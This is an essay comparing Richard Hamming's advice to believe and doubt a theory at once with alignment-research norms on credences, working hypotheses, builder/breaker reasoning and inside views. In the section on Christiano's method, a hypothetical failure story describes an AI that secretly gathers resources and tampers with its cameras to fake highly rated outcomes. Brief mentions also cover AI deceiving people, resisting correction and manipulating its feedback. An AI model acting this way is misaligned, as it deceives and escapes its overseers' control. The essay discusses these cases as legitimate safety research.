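# Hamming's advice to believe a theory and doubt it, and its counterparts in AI alignment research

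## What Hamming said about believing and doubting a theory

Richard Hamming (1915–1998) was an American mathematician who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories from 1946 to 1976. He is best known for his work on error-correcting codes, which let computers detect and correct errors in data. On 7 March 1986 he gave a talk, "You and Your Research", on why so few scientists do work that lasts. One trait he saw in great scientists was the ability to believe a theory and doubt it at the same time. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, have related norms. They urge one another to state how sure they are, revise their views readily and build their own models. How closely these norms match Hamming's advice depends on what he meant, and his wording changed over the years.

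Hamming gave the 1986 talk to about 200 people at Bell Communications Research in New Jersey, and J. F. Kaiser later transcribed the tape. He had been giving versions of it since at least 1979, according to the writer Gwern's annotated edition. *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986) traces his interest in the question to Los Alamos, where he ran the computing machines for the atomic bomb project so that the physicists could get back to physics. He felt like a stooge and was envious, and he wanted to know what made Richard Feynman, Enrico Fermi and his own boss, Hans Bethe, so different from him. He kept asking this at Bell Labs, where he shared an office for a while with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. He read biographies and autobiographies, and he asked scientists directly how they had come to do what they did. The talk therefore draws on four decades of observation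 and questioning by one man who had unusually good access to leading scientists.

Hamming called the trait "ambiguity", meaning a tolerance of it, and said he had been slow to see its importance. He thought most people like to settle whether something is true. Great scientists, he said, believe a theory "enough to go ahead" but doubt it "enough to notice the errors and faults", which lets them build the theory that replaces it. He added that scientists never notice the flaws if they believe too much and never start if they doubt too much.

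Hamming said that most great scientists know why their theories are true, but also know of "some slight misfits" and do not forget them. A misfit is an observation that a theory does not quite explain but that does not refute it. Researchers can ignore a misfit for years and eventually forget it, because it does not force a decision as a refutation does. Hamming wanted them to keep track of misfits and watch for a way to explain them or change the theory to fit. He said that great contributions often come from this work, and rarely from adding another decimal place. His talk contains a good example, though he used it to make a point about independence of mind. As a boy, Einstein asked what a light wave would look like to someone travelling alongside it, saw that the answer contradicted electromagnetic theory, and years later produced special relativity.

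Hamming cited Charles Darwin for the habit of keeping track of contrary evidence. In the extracts in *Charles Darwin from his Autobiography*, Darwin says that for many years, whenever he met a published fact, a new observation or a thought that went against his general results, he made a note of it "without fail and at once". He did this because he had found that contrary evidence was "far more apt to escape" his memory than favourable evidence. He wrote that, because of this habit, critics of *On the Origin of Species* raised very few objections that he had not already noticed and tried to answer.

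The rule makes up for a bias in memory, so a convinced scientist can follow it as well as a doubtful one. But it covers only the contrary facts and thoughts that a person happens to meet. Darwin had his theory by October 1838 and wrote sketches of it in 1842 and 1844. At that stage he had still overlooked the question of why the descendants of one stock grow more and more unlike each other, an oversight that astonished him in old age.

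Darwin also supported the other half of Hamming's advice, to believe a theory, in a passage Hamming did not cite. He described himself as "not very sceptical". He thought a good deal of scepticism saves a scientist time, but he had met quite a few men whom it had discouraged from doing experiments that would have been useful.

Hamming rewrote the passage on ambiguity at least twice. In a 1993 article, again titled *You and your research*, he applied it to whatever a person learns. In 1997 he turned his course at the Naval Postgraduate School in California into a book, *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, whose last chapter is also titled *You and Your Research*. In the book, he wrote that great people "can both believe and disbelieve at the same time", and that they believe in their organisation and their field of research. (One reprint of the chapter has the date of the 1986 talk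 on its cover, so the two are easy to confuse, but only the chapter refers to "the previous 29 chapters".)

| Text | What one believes and doubts | Cost of too much belief | Cost of too much doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming, 1986 talk | A theory | The flaws go unnoticed | The work never starts |
| Hamming, 1993 article | What one has learned | One misses the new view that transforms a field | One can do little at all |
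| Hamming, 1997 chapter | One's organisation and field | One misses the chances for significant improvement | One gets little done, probably only improvements of 2%, 5% or 10% |

In the 1997 chapter, but not in the talk, Hamming admitted that he did not have "the faintest idea" how to teach the tolerance of ambiguity. Other people have proposed methods for something close to it, such as stating odds. The admission is a little odd, because anyone can teach Darwin's rule in a sentence. Hamming also told readers elsewhere in the book to doubt on purpose, because people too often see what they want to see, in a passage that appears in *Quotes from The Art of Doing Science and Engineering*. Presumably he meant that he could not teach people to keep working wholeheartedly on a theory while keeping a list of objections to it.

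Alignment researchers have more exact words for some of this. A *credence* is how probable a person thinks a claim is, from 0 to 100%. *Calibration* is how well credences match outcomes. If a person is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims they hold at 70% turn out to be true. In the alignment community, an *inside view* is one that someone has reasoned out from their own model of how things work. *Deference* is adopting a view because people one judges more expert hold it.

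Alignment researchers know Hamming's talk mainly for another part, in which he describes asking colleagues what the important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Hamming Questions* is about that question, and *Research Hamming Questions*, an exercise that the alignment researcher John Wentworth published in 2022, starts from it. Alignment researchers' norms about belief may resemble Hamming's advice without having come from it.

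### Three readings of the advice

The simplest reading of Hamming's advice is that a researcher should have moderate confidence in a theory, say, 60%, which is high enough to act on and low enough to keep them alert. His talk of "enough", "too much" and "balance" fits this reading, as does his complaint that most people want a thing to be either true or not.

But a middling credence would not do what Hamming wanted, which was to help researchers start work on a theory and remember the evidence against it. A researcher can sensibly start on a theory they think is only 10% likely to be true if testing it takes few resources and success would matter a great deal. And a credence of 60% gives nobody a reason to remember a particular awkward measurement. Hamming's example of Darwin also counts against this reading. Darwin wrote that by 1837 or 1838 he had become "convinced" that species change,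 and he saw no conflict between such convictions and keeping notes of contrary facts.

The 1997 wording, "believe and disbelieve", points instead to full belief and full doubt together. Taken literally, this is incoherent, since a person's credences in a claim and in its denial have to add up to 100%. The example in the 1997 chapter is milder, though. Hamming asked his readers to believe that their organisation and field are the best there are, and also that there is much room for improvement. Those two beliefs do not conflict, because the best available thing may still be poor. Similarly, a person can be 95% confident that a theory is the best anyone has and also 95% confident that it will need replacing. Hamming may have been making a psychological point, that great scientists live with contradictory attitudes. He did say that great people do it all the time, but he gave no example that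 requires it.

On a third reading, the researcher is committed to the problem and treats the theory only as a *working hypothesis*, a claim they act on for now, however likely they think it is to be true. The 1986 talk gives this reading some support. After describing the misfits and what to do about them, Hamming said, "It comes down to an emotional commitment." He added that most great scientists are "completely committed to their problem", but did not say that they are committed to their theory.

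Darwin fits this description well. He called his love of natural science "steady and ardent", yet he tried to keep his mind free to give up any hypothesis, "however much beloved". As far as he could remember, he had to drop or greatly modify every hypothesis he first formed, except the one about coral reefs.

Darwin's work on primroses and cowslips is an example. Some of these plants have flowers with a long pistil (the female organ) and short stamens (the male ones), and others have the reverse. Darwin became "almost convinced" that the plants were evolving separate sexes and that the short organs were dwindling. If so, a cross between a short pistil and pollen from short stamens should have done badly. That cross produced more seeds than any of the other three, and he gave the theory up. He kept working on the problem, found that both forms were perfect hermaphrodites, and wrote that hardly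 anything else in his scientific life had given him so much satisfaction.

This third reading makes the best advice and is probably the closest to the 1986 text, but Hamming never stated it explicitly. His remark about commitment leads into his next topic, how the subconscious will solve a problem if it has nothing else to work on, and it is unclear what the "it" in "it comes down to" refers to. He also did say that scientists believe the *theory* enough to go ahead. He may have been describing how certain people behaved without deciding what they were thinking.

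The choice matters for the comparison with alignment research. If conviction in a theory sustains people through years of hard work, a norm of stating modest credences could reduce researchers' drive. But if commitment to the problem sustains them, they can say a theory has a 30% chance of being right without losing motivation.

### Evidence drawn from successes

Hamming looked for what great scientists have in common, but shared traits alone can't show what makes them great. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 scientists, 20 are great, and 18 of those 20 tolerate ambiguity. If 882 of the other 980 also tolerate it, then 2% of the people with the trait are great (18 of 900) and so are 2% of the people without it (2 of 100), so the trait makes no difference. If only 98 of the others have it, the figures are about 16% (18 of 116) and 0.2% (2 of 884), and the trait looks very important. Someone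 who interviewed only the 20 great scientists would find 18 with the trait in both cases, and so couldn't tell which case was true.

Hamming deliberately studied successes and recommended that others do the same. In a passage of the 1997 book that appears in *Random Notes from R. W. Hamming, Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, he argued that this is more efficient than studying failures because there are so many ways of being wrong and so few of being right. In a 1995 lecture, which Gwern quotes in the annotated edition, he said more bluntly that people who study failures will know how to fail. Studying successes is a reasonable policy for someone looking for habits to copy, but it is a poor way to find out whether a habit has any effect, because the people who failed may have had it too.

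Hamming reported that great scientists find the struggle worth it, but he conceded, "It's a biased sample", because he had never dared to ask those who had not done great work. He repeated the concession in 1993, but did not extend it to his claims about the traits of great scientists.

Hamming had a rough comparison for some of those traits. He had noticed that people who worked with their office doors closed got more done each day but ten years later were working on slightly the wrong problems, while people with open doors more often did important work. He admitted that he could not prove which caused which. He offered no such comparison for tolerance of ambiguity, and the only scientist he named as an example was one he knew from a book.

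Part of the advice needs no survey to support it, since people must start work to produce anything and must see a fault before they can repair it. But Hamming's evidence doesn't show whether great scientists balance belief and doubt more often than their forgotten colleagues did, or whether trying to copy them helps anyone.

Hindsight makes this harder still, as Hamming partly recognised. In the 1993 article he described two opposite errors, giving up too soon and persisting without ever getting a result, and thought the second quite common. He cited Einstein as a warning. Einstein spent most of his later life on a unified theory and died with no significant results, perhaps because he had attacked the problem too early or because it was the wrong problem. Hamming wrote that knowing when to persist is hard: "if you are wrong then you are stubborn", and if you turn out to be right you are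 "strong willed".

In hindsight, a scientist who pressed on despite facts that didn't fit the theory seems to have balanced belief and doubt well if they succeeded, and to have believed too much if they failed. Anyone who judges the balance after the result is in will therefore find it in nearly every success. That doesn't help a researcher halfway through a *research agenda*, a line of work that rests on one theory or approach and lasts for months or years. Such a researcher can at least check whether they are keeping a list of facts that don't fit, as Darwin did, because they can check this before anyone knows how the work will turn out.

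## Two methods: stating odds and taking turns

A researcher who has kept a list of facts that don't fit a theory still has to decide whether to carry on with it, and Hamming gave no procedure for this. Alignment researchers, and other people who write about judgement, have proposed two. One is to estimate the theory's chances and carry on only while the odds justify the effort, which doesn't require believing the theory. The other is to believe and doubt at different times, by arguing for the theory as strongly as possible and then attacking it.

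### Acting on odds

Philosophers have long distinguished believing a claim from relying on it. L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), treated belief as a disposition to feel that a claim is true, and acceptance as a policy of using the claim as a premise. People can choose what they accept but not what they believe. Belief also comes in degrees, while acceptance is all or nothing, because a premise is either in use or it isn't. A defence lawyer can accept a client's innocence throughout a trial while privately thinking the client guilty. Similarly, a researcher can use a theory as a premise every day while thinking it only 30% likely to be true, and so can, in one sense, "believe and disbelieve" it without contradiction.

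Bas van Fraassen used the word "accept" differently. On his view, scientists who accept a theory believe only that it is right about what people can observe, and commit themselves to working within it. A physicist could accept a theory of electrons without believing that electrons exist. Scientific realists disagree. They may hold that choosing a theory involves believing it to be at least approximately true, as Lichtenstein puts it in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement* (2021). Van Fraassen's version does not suit Hamming's scientist very well, because misfits are observations, and someone who knows of several has reason to doubt that the theory is right even about what people can observe. Paglieri also objects, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, that van Fraassen's acceptance is only shorthand for a combination of simpler attitudes. If the same is true of a working hypothesis,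 the simpler parts are presumably a credence and a plan, and a researcher may as well state both.

Larry Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it matters most here. (Laudan's "acceptance" is close to what Cohen called belief, and his "pursuit" is closer to Cohen's acceptance.) Scientists can reasonably pursue a theory that has less support than its rival if, for example, they have lately been solving problems faster with it. The philosopher Cabrera applies this distinction to string theory, whose critics accuse its supporters of betraying the scientific method, while some defenders want to broaden the method to include it. He thinks both sides confuse whether the evidence justifies the theory with whether it is worth working on. A physicist can consistently think that string theory is worth working on but not justified by the evidence.

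Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research, stated odds for his own alignment work. In *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021), he set out to find a way of training AI systems for which he could tell no plausible story that ends with the AI strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. He guessed that he had a 25–50% chance of finding such a method, which was high enough that he was "very excited to gamble on it". Failure would have some value too, since it would probably turn up simple cases in which misalignment looks inevitable.

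Many people told Christiano 50% was far too optimistic. He replied that the figure came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions", which would be a crazy basis for confidence but was enough to justify 50%. He said his figure would have been much lower ten years earlier. He also argued that in mathematics and theoretical computer science, people surprisingly often either solve a problem or get a clear picture of why they can't. Even so, he listed feasibility among his biggest worries about the method. He wanted experimental work done in parallel because he thought there was a good chance, perhaps 50%, that no big theoretical insight was coming.

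Suppose a researcher has to choose between two projects. Work on a theory is worth 10 if the theory is true and nothing if it is false. A safe project is worth 2 either way. If the researcher's credence in the theory is 30%, working on it has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so it is the better choice even though the theory is probably false. It stays the better choice as long as the credence is above 20%.

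Then independent misfits appear one at a time, each 1.5 times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. By Bayes' rule, each misfit divides the odds on the theory by 1.5.

| Misfits counted | Odds on the theory | Credence | Expected value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 to 7 | 30% | 3.0 | The theory |
| One | 2 to 7 | 22% | 2.2 | The theory |
| Two | 4 to 21 | 16% | 1.6 | The safe project |

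The second misfit is no more serious than the first, and it changes the decision only because the researcher is still counting the first. A researcher who forgets each misfit before the next arrives goes back to 30% every time, drops to 22% and carries on. After ten misfits their credence should be below 1%, but they would still be working on the theory. So Darwin's rule of writing down contrary facts at once matters a great deal, even to a researcher who judges each fact well when it comes up.

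The example also shows when persistence is reasonable. If both misfits come from the same faulty instrument, they count as one and the researcher should stay with the theory. If the theory would be worth 20 instead of 10, the researcher should switch only after the fourth misfit. A person working on a very high-stakes problem can therefore tolerate a lot of contrary evidence without being stubborn.

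An obvious objection is that nobody can measure the ratio of 1.5. If each misfit were twice as likely if the theory were false, the researcher should switch after one misfit. If it were 1.1 times as likely, they should switch after six. Abram Demski (2022), in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, warned of a similar problem with a different number, the count of assumptions that can fail before the argument for a plan's safety fails too. A paper might report an impressive margin of six even though none of its safety arguments is conclusive by the reader's own standards. The objection is a good reason to distrust the exact switching point a calculation gives, but a much weaker reason to stop counting, because a researcher who doesn't count misfits will misjudge when to switch at any of these ratios.

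Rough numbers also make it easier to change one's mind. *Strong Opinions Strongly Overrated* (2019), a blog post, advises people to say "I'm 90% sure" because it is easier to go from 90% to 60% than to give up a belief held as certain. In the extreme case, under Bayes' rule, no evidence can lower a credence of exactly 100% unless that evidence would be impossible if the belief were true.

A more serious worry is that odds don't motivate people. Hamming thought that scientists who doubt too much never start, and a person who keeps putting the odds at 30% might well work less hard than one who is sure. Christiano is at least one counterexample. In 2026 he returned to ARC as its executive director, to work on a newer approach that looks for explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers'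 labour obsolete, and called it an exceptional opportunity. (His 2021 figure was about a different goal, so this is not a fall from it.) But people who are comfortable gambling on a 10% chance may be unusual, and others may have left such projects or never joined them.

### Believing and doubting in turn

The forecaster Paul Saffo has a slogan for the other method, "strong opinions, weakly held". He explained it in a blog post on 26 July 2008 but said it had been his mantra since the mid-1980s, and it is in the title of EDUCAUSE's *Paul Saffo Interview* from 1998. Saffo advised making a forecast early from whatever information is available, trying to prove it wrong, using what one learns to direct the search for more information, and then forecasting again. He thought a series of lousy forecasts was often the fastest way to a useful one.

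Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a fuller version in *Learning By Writing* (2022). He uses the method to form views on large questions, including whether AI could make this the most important century of all time. He reads one to three prominent pieces on each side, then writes down a hypothesis long before he is qualified to have one. He states it boldly, defends it aggressively and tries to rebut the best counterarguments, but this "generally fails almost immediately". He then lists the weaknesses of his case, reads about the one most likely to change his mind, and revises the hypothesis or switches sides. He repeats this many times before asking others for criticism.

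His example was the claim that life has got steadily better throughout history. In his first draft, he argued that hunter-gatherers were very violent, which fitted the trend. When he looked for weaknesses, he noticed that all his charts came from books that might be biased, that he had only skimmed the critics, and that he had ignored everything about hunter-gatherers' lives except violence. So he argued the opposite, that hunter-gatherers had got important things right, such as mental health and relations between the sexes, and that farming had ruined these. He came to think both versions were wrong, and after several more rounds he concluded that violence among hunter-gatherers was high, but probably got worse after farming began and declined only later.

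Writing early helped Karnofsky decide what to read. After he wrote that a huge number of charts showed improvement over the last few hundred years, he could see that checking any one of them closely would be a poor use of time, and that his case was weak for the period before that. He said he still ended up agreeing with the experts or with conventional wisdom about half the time.

Karnofsky says that a hypothesis at this early stage is there to raise questions more than to be right, so he accepts it in Cohen's sense and may not believe it at all. But his follow-up, *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems* (2022), which keeps the cycle and adds advice on surviving it, recommends an "unshakable conviction" that one has something useful to say, even after losing track of what it is. This is close to the reading of Hamming in which scientists commit to a problem and hold their theories loosely.

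Christiano's 2021 method also alternates between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. In one of his algorithms, which uses human feedback, an AI watches the world through cameras, and a model learns to predict what the cameras will show after each action. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the AI looks for plans with high predicted ratings.

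Christiano then told a story in which this goes badly wrong. The predicting model comes to understand the world better than people do, so it can predict the results of plans that they could never follow. Some of those plans involve gaining enough influence to tamper with the cameras and make them show a convincing fiction. Since the fiction can look much better than any real future, the AI picks a plan to secretly gather resources and create that fiction. Christiano thought such an outcome was pretty likely eventually but far from certain. That was enough for him to abandon the algorithm and look for a better one, beginning with AI assistants that would help people judge the plans.

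He also tried to break his own stories by adding detail until it was clear whether they were coherent. In one, an AI learned to predict everything by simulating the world atom by atom. This turned out to be impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He felt what he called a temporary sigh of relief, then found that the problem came back in a less extreme version of the story.

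Christiano's alternation is much harsher than Hamming's advice. Hamming's scientist knows of facts that don't quite fit and carries on, whereas Christiano treated a failure story as "basically plausible until proven implausible" and rejected an algorithm over a single such story. He did this because he wanted an algorithm that would work even in the worst case.

Christiano's method was harsh, but it didn't make him drop an approach as soon as someone found a fault. In the comments on the post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked why he had stayed so long with iterated amplification, the approach in which assistants help people to judge. People had already objected around 2016 that it seemed unable to handle tasks such as translation if those involved knew only one of the languages, and Shah thought the later argument against it was much the same. Christiano answered that he had probably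 had a story about how the approach could fail almost from the start, but until mid-2017 he had thought something like it might work without too many big changes. He seems to have treated the objection the way Hamming's scientists treat a misfit, as a known fault in something still worth working on.

ARC later presented the method as a dialogue between a Builder, who proposes plans, and a Breaker, who looks for counterexamples. Demski thought of the two as partners, each mainly responsible for avoiding a different kind of error, and pointed out that they could argue about probabilities instead of the worst case. A commenter objected that the game leads people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". For example, a researcher who hears that a simple training method might produce an AI that manipulates its own feedback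 might discard the method, when an experiment could show when the danger is real. Demski replied that the Builder is free to make that argument, and that people who treat counterexamples as knockdown arguments may be playing the game badly.

The reply is fair about the rules, but in practice a person who plays both parts may be better at breaking than at building. The Alignment Research Center still says it rejects an algorithm if it can see any plausible story of eventual failure, and it acknowledges that it may therefore completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. The method is fast because researchers can rule out most algorithms on paper. That may suit a group that wants a fallback in case the usual methods fail, but it would be a bad approach for the whole field.

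In 2025 Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), advised researchers to balance belief and doubt differently at different stages of a project. While they are exploring, he thinks it does little harm to believe false things for a while, provided they move fast and try to disprove each belief as they form it. They should not be so sceptical that they never follow up promising but unproven ideas, because following them up leads to good experiments. Once they are testing a few definite hypotheses, he wants them to be careful and quantitative, choose examples at random, and check dull explanations for their results. At that stage he finds it useful to ask which hypothesis makes an observation more likely, though he considers it overkill to put a number on everything. He also advises keeping planning separate from doing the work. Researchers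 should stop to review their priorities, ideally at least once a day, and otherwise follow the plan without worrying whether it is the best one.

Nanda's version helps people who find the odds discouraging, since they can work without looking at them until the next review. But it works only if they review honestly. He warned that being insufficiently sceptical just feels like doing research, and that simply telling oneself to be more sceptical is not very effective.

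The main objection to taking turns is that the turn for doubt may never come, because people grow attached to what they have argued for. *Strong Opinions Strongly Overrated* makes this complaint about Saffo's slogan, and adds that a person who sounds certain makes it hard for others to speak up. In Commoncog's *‘Strong Opinions, Weakly Held’ Doesn't Work That Well*, Cedric Chin said he had tried the slogan between 2013 and 2016 while running a company, and had seen it fail. He said that people who haven't read Saffo use it as a licence to defend bad opinions loudly until the evidence becomes overwhelming, while those who have read him don't know when to switch.

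Chin imagined a firm that has decided to enter one part of the market for self-service checkouts. Over a couple of months, it comes across small hints that the market is crowded, such as a competitor's brochure on a client's table. No single hint is enough to overturn a strong opinion, and someone who can only believe or disbelieve has no way to add them up. The forgetful researcher has the same problem, and Chin recommended the same solution, stating a probability. He and his boss would say they were about 70% confident in a market and agree on when to check back.

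Then, in April 2026, Chin told readers to ignore the whole essay. He had come to think that strong opinions work if a person commits to one and has explicit expectations that events could violate. He took this from a theory of how experts make sense of situations, published in 2007 by Gary Klein and three colleagues. According to a reader's comment on Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, Klein's group found that people who tried to keep an open mind or delay forming a view did worse than experts in nearly every natural setting the group examined. As described there, the finding is weak evidence for committing early, because experts also know more, which may explain the whole difference.

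Chin's revised advice is still good, because stating an expectation in advance makes a misfit much harder to overlook. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has some expectations of this kind. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account, says that ARC's plan depends on identifying structure in a network and using it to predict the network's behaviour, and admits that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of this problem. It says that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The statement would be stronger with a date. Christiano has partly provided one, since he thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

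To counter attachment, Karnofsky instead suggests constantly checking in with someone who knows the topic and cares less about the original plan. He would have people admit when their arguments for a point aren't very good, or when they dread the next section and don't know why. If nobody is available, he suggests imagining an outsider who interrupts. That seems a poor substitute, because the imaginary outsider shares the writer's blind spots.

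### Whether a doubt should end

Saffo, Karnofsky and Christiano all expect a round of doubt to produce a result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whose essays shaped the alignment community's norms, made this a general rule in *The Proper Use of Doubt* (2007). He held that a reasonable doubt begins with a specific reason to suspect that a belief is wrong. That reason suggests something to investigate, and the investigation should destroy either the belief or the doubt. If it destroys neither, the doubt "might as well have never existed at all". He was attacking people who profess doubt to seem rational, which he said no more makes them rational than a white coat makes someone a doctor.

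Part of this rule conflicts with Karnofsky's practice. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would pretend to doubt what they don't doubt, but Karnofsky sometimes argues the opposite of his view before anything has convinced him that it is wrong. In the example about history, this led him to evidence he might not otherwise have looked for. Pretended doubt can evidently be useful if it leads a person to investigate, and Yudkowsky's complaint is about doubt that leads to no investigation.

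The conflict with Hamming is deeper, because he admired scientists who live with misfits for years. In the worked example, the first misfit leaves the researcher on the same project with a credence of 22%, so by Yudkowsky's standard it might as well not have existed. Yet the second misfit would not have changed the decision without the first.

Yudkowsky could answer that the first misfit lowered the credence immediately, leaving nothing more to doubt. He also allowed people to stop investigating when the search would take more effort than its likely results are worth. His answer about credence is nearly right for choosing between projects. A researcher who remembers the figure of 22% can forget the misfit behind it and still switch projects at the proper time, unless two misfits later turn out to have had the same cause and should have been counted as one.

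But Hamming wanted scientists to remember misfits so that they could build the next theory, and a credence is no use for that. A researcher with a credence of 22% in a theory thinks something is probably wrong with it, but only the misfits give clues to what a better theory would have to explain.

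## Whether each researcher needs an independent view

A researcher has to know what a theory predicts to notice when evidence doesn't fit it, and someone who took the theory on trust may not know. This is one reason alignment researchers urge newcomers to form an inside view of why AI might be dangerous and what research would help, instead of deferring to experts.

Forecasters use "inside view" in a different sense, taken from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They mean predicting from the details of a case while ignoring base rates, the record of how similar cases turned out. A doctoral student who adds up the weeks each chapter should take is using the inside view. One who asks how long other students took is using the outside view, and will usually make the better forecast. Nanda, in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), warned readers not to confuse the two senses. An inside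 view in the alignment sense can fully use base rates, as long as the person holding it understands why they apply. So the poor record of forecasters who ignore base rates doesn't count against the alignment norm.

### Why a detailed model helps

John Wentworth (2023) makes the best argument for the norm in *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP*. He argues that even a wrong model lets a researcher test things systematically and work out which other beliefs a result should change. He compares two people walking around a dark room. One bumps into things and roughly remembers where, but keeps hitting the same wall in new places. The other feels the surface, guesses that it is a wall, and plans a route to avoid it. The second person will sometimes be wrong about where the walls are, but can find out by reaching for one and touching nothing.

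In a comment on the post, Wentworth gave an example from machine learning. Training a neural network is like walking downhill in a landscape where height stands for error. Suppose training is going badly. One researcher thinks the landscape has long, thin valleys, so progress along the bottom is very slow. They can measure the shape of the landscape, try a training method suited to such valleys, and check whether the steps zigzag from side to side. If the model is right, these tests should all agree, and if they don't, the researcher has to rethink several related beliefs. Another researcher thinks training is stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest one, and has basically one test to try, which is to start again from other random places. Wentworth argued that the first model is more useful whether or not it is true.

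The argument shows that a researcher needs a detailed model, but not that the model has to be their own. Wentworth was comparing people who have models with people who have none. Someone who works on interpretability only because respected people recommend it has no model for an odd result to contradict. But an apprentice who has learned a mentor's model thoroughly can recognize an odd result as well as the mentor can. Nanda said that access to his mentor at Anthropic, Chris Olah, had made him a far more effective researcher, and that absorbing Olah's way of thinking was one of his top priorities. He advised newcomers to ask researchers why their work reduces the danger from AI, paraphrase the answer, and let the researcher correct them. Later they can compare several people's models, drop the parts they disagree with and add their own ideas.

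How much a model matters also depends on how quickly people find out whether their work is good. Wentworth granted that people without a model can make most of the progress in a field with good feedback and plenty of easy discoveries. His grandfather did reasonably well as an estate agent without knowing that clients chose him because they knew him from town events and politics. When he withdrew from these in old age, business slowed, and he didn't know why. Alignment researchers get quick feedback on many experiments but very little on whether a whole agenda will make advanced AI safe, so they can't rely on trial and error to answer that question.

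### The trouble with asking everyone for a view

Nanda thought the advice to form an inside view meant that he had to settle, alone and before he graduated, whether AI safety was a real problem and which research was best. He also felt that choosing his work based on other people's judgement was wrong and would lower his standing. Since many smart people disagreed, the task seemed basically impossible, and the anxiety almost made him give up on the field. It helped him to learn that he could try the work without settling the question first. He did three internships in a year, knowing that he could still go into finance, and his views developed as he worked.

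Nanda's experience shows that the norm can do harm, but not that inside views are unreliable. He argued that they are unreliable because able researchers hold models that contradict one another, so they can't all be right, even though each person's own model feels like a plain description of the world. He guessed that a newcomer who picked one of five leading alignment researchers at random and adopted all of that person's beliefs would be right more often than the vast majority of people with inside views.

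Nobody has tested that guess, and Nanda's own advice on whom to trust counts against it. He recommended asking whether people would know if they were wrong, so he was much more willing to disagree with professors of moral philosophy than with mathematicians, who find out whether their proofs work. On the big questions, alignment researchers are more like the philosophers. Their poor feedback makes the experts' views unreliable, as well as a newcomer's inside view.

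The pressure Nanda described can also lead people to hide that they are deferring. More recently, someone who had talked one to one with roughly 75 people on AI safety and governance fellowships reported that a large fraction could not explain from first principles why AI is dangerous. The fellowships last 8 to 12 weeks, mentors usually want help with their own agendas, and a finished paper impresses employers more than a clearer understanding does. Fellows also find it very uncomfortable to admit that they don't know why superintelligent AI would be a threat, so the most confused are the least likely to say so. The writer's sample leaned towards governance, and the estimate was an impression from conversations, but Wentworth had made a similar complaint in 2023. He thought people who feel like impostors are mostly right that they don't know what they are doing, and that the real harm comes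 from having to pretend otherwise. He wanted them to say openly that they were still building their models.

A norm that makes deference shameful therefore defeats its own purpose, because people who hide their confusion can't ask the questions that would clear it up. It would be better to ask newcomers to say which beliefs they have worked out themselves and which they have borrowed. Nanda tries to make this distinction about his own beliefs.

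### Working on a view one would bet against

Nanda keeps two sets of beliefs. One is what he believes "by my own lights", from his own intuitions and models. The other is what he believes all things considered, after giving weight to what other people think. He expects the second to be more accurate and defers a lot on big decisions, but he relies on a detailed model for the many small choices a researcher makes every day.

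Keeping the two apart also helps other people avoid counting the same opinion several times. In Nanda's example, he works on a problem because Alice thinks it matters. Bob is a little sceptical of Alice alone, but he sees that two people believe in the problem and joins them. Charlie then sees three people who believe in it. He should count this as one person's judgement, just as two misfits from the same faulty instrument count as one. He can only do that if the others tell him where their beliefs came from.

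The compromise can require people to work from a view they think is probably wrong. Nanda imagined ten good researchers who all believe different things. His all-things-considered view should give each of them a 10% chance of being right. But he thought he would get much more done by picking one at random, adopting that person's views completely and working on their agenda.

This is true only if progress on an agenda grows more than in proportion to the time spent on it. Suppose a researcher has ten months and ten agendas to choose from, only one of which is correct, and one month on the correct agenda produces 1 unit of progress. If ten months on it would produce 10 units, picking one agenda at random gives an expected 10% × 10 = 1 unit, the same as spending a month on each. If ten months would produce 30 units, because the researcher gets better at the work, picking one gives an expected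 3 units. Concentrating on one agenda probably does help to some extent in most research, since it takes months to learn an agenda well enough to contribute.

It is less clear whether people can be wholehearted about a view they think is 90% likely to be wrong. Nanda wrote that it is really hard to work on something one doesn't believe in, and his main personal reason for forming an inside view was motivation. But he said he feels fine about the work as long as he is trying hard to think for himself, even if he knows his conclusions may be wrong. He and Christiano, who happily gambles on a 10% chance, show that some people can do this, but their examples don't show how many can.

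Working on an agenda one expects to fail is easier than it sounds, because the doubt applies to the agenda as a whole, and most of the daily work depends on smaller claims. An interpretability researcher might give the agenda a 10% chance of preventing a disaster but be 80% sure that a particular part of a network detects French text. They can believe the second claim, test it and care about the answer. After a year of immersion, though, the 10% may creep up without any new evidence. Writing the figure down at the start, along with the reasons for it, would make this easier to notice.

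### Leaving the balance to the group

If ten researchers each adopt a different one of the ten views, the field as a whole still doubts every agenda, even if each researcher is completely absorbed in one. Perhaps the group, rather than each researcher, needs to balance belief and doubt as Hamming advised. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, came close to Hamming's advice in a 1959 lecture, "The Essential Tension", when he said that a successful scientist must often be a traditionalist and an iconoclast at once. In a footnote he added that, strictly speaking, the professional group must be both, not the individual. He later argued that a new theory gets a proper test because some scientists work within it while others work within its older rival. If they all followed the same rule for choosing theories, they would all switch at the same moment.

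The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher asked how a group could divide itself up this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), he argued in 1990 that scientists who care only about the truth might all pursue whichever approach looks most promising at first. He suggested that a desire for fame and fortune could draw some of them to other approaches.

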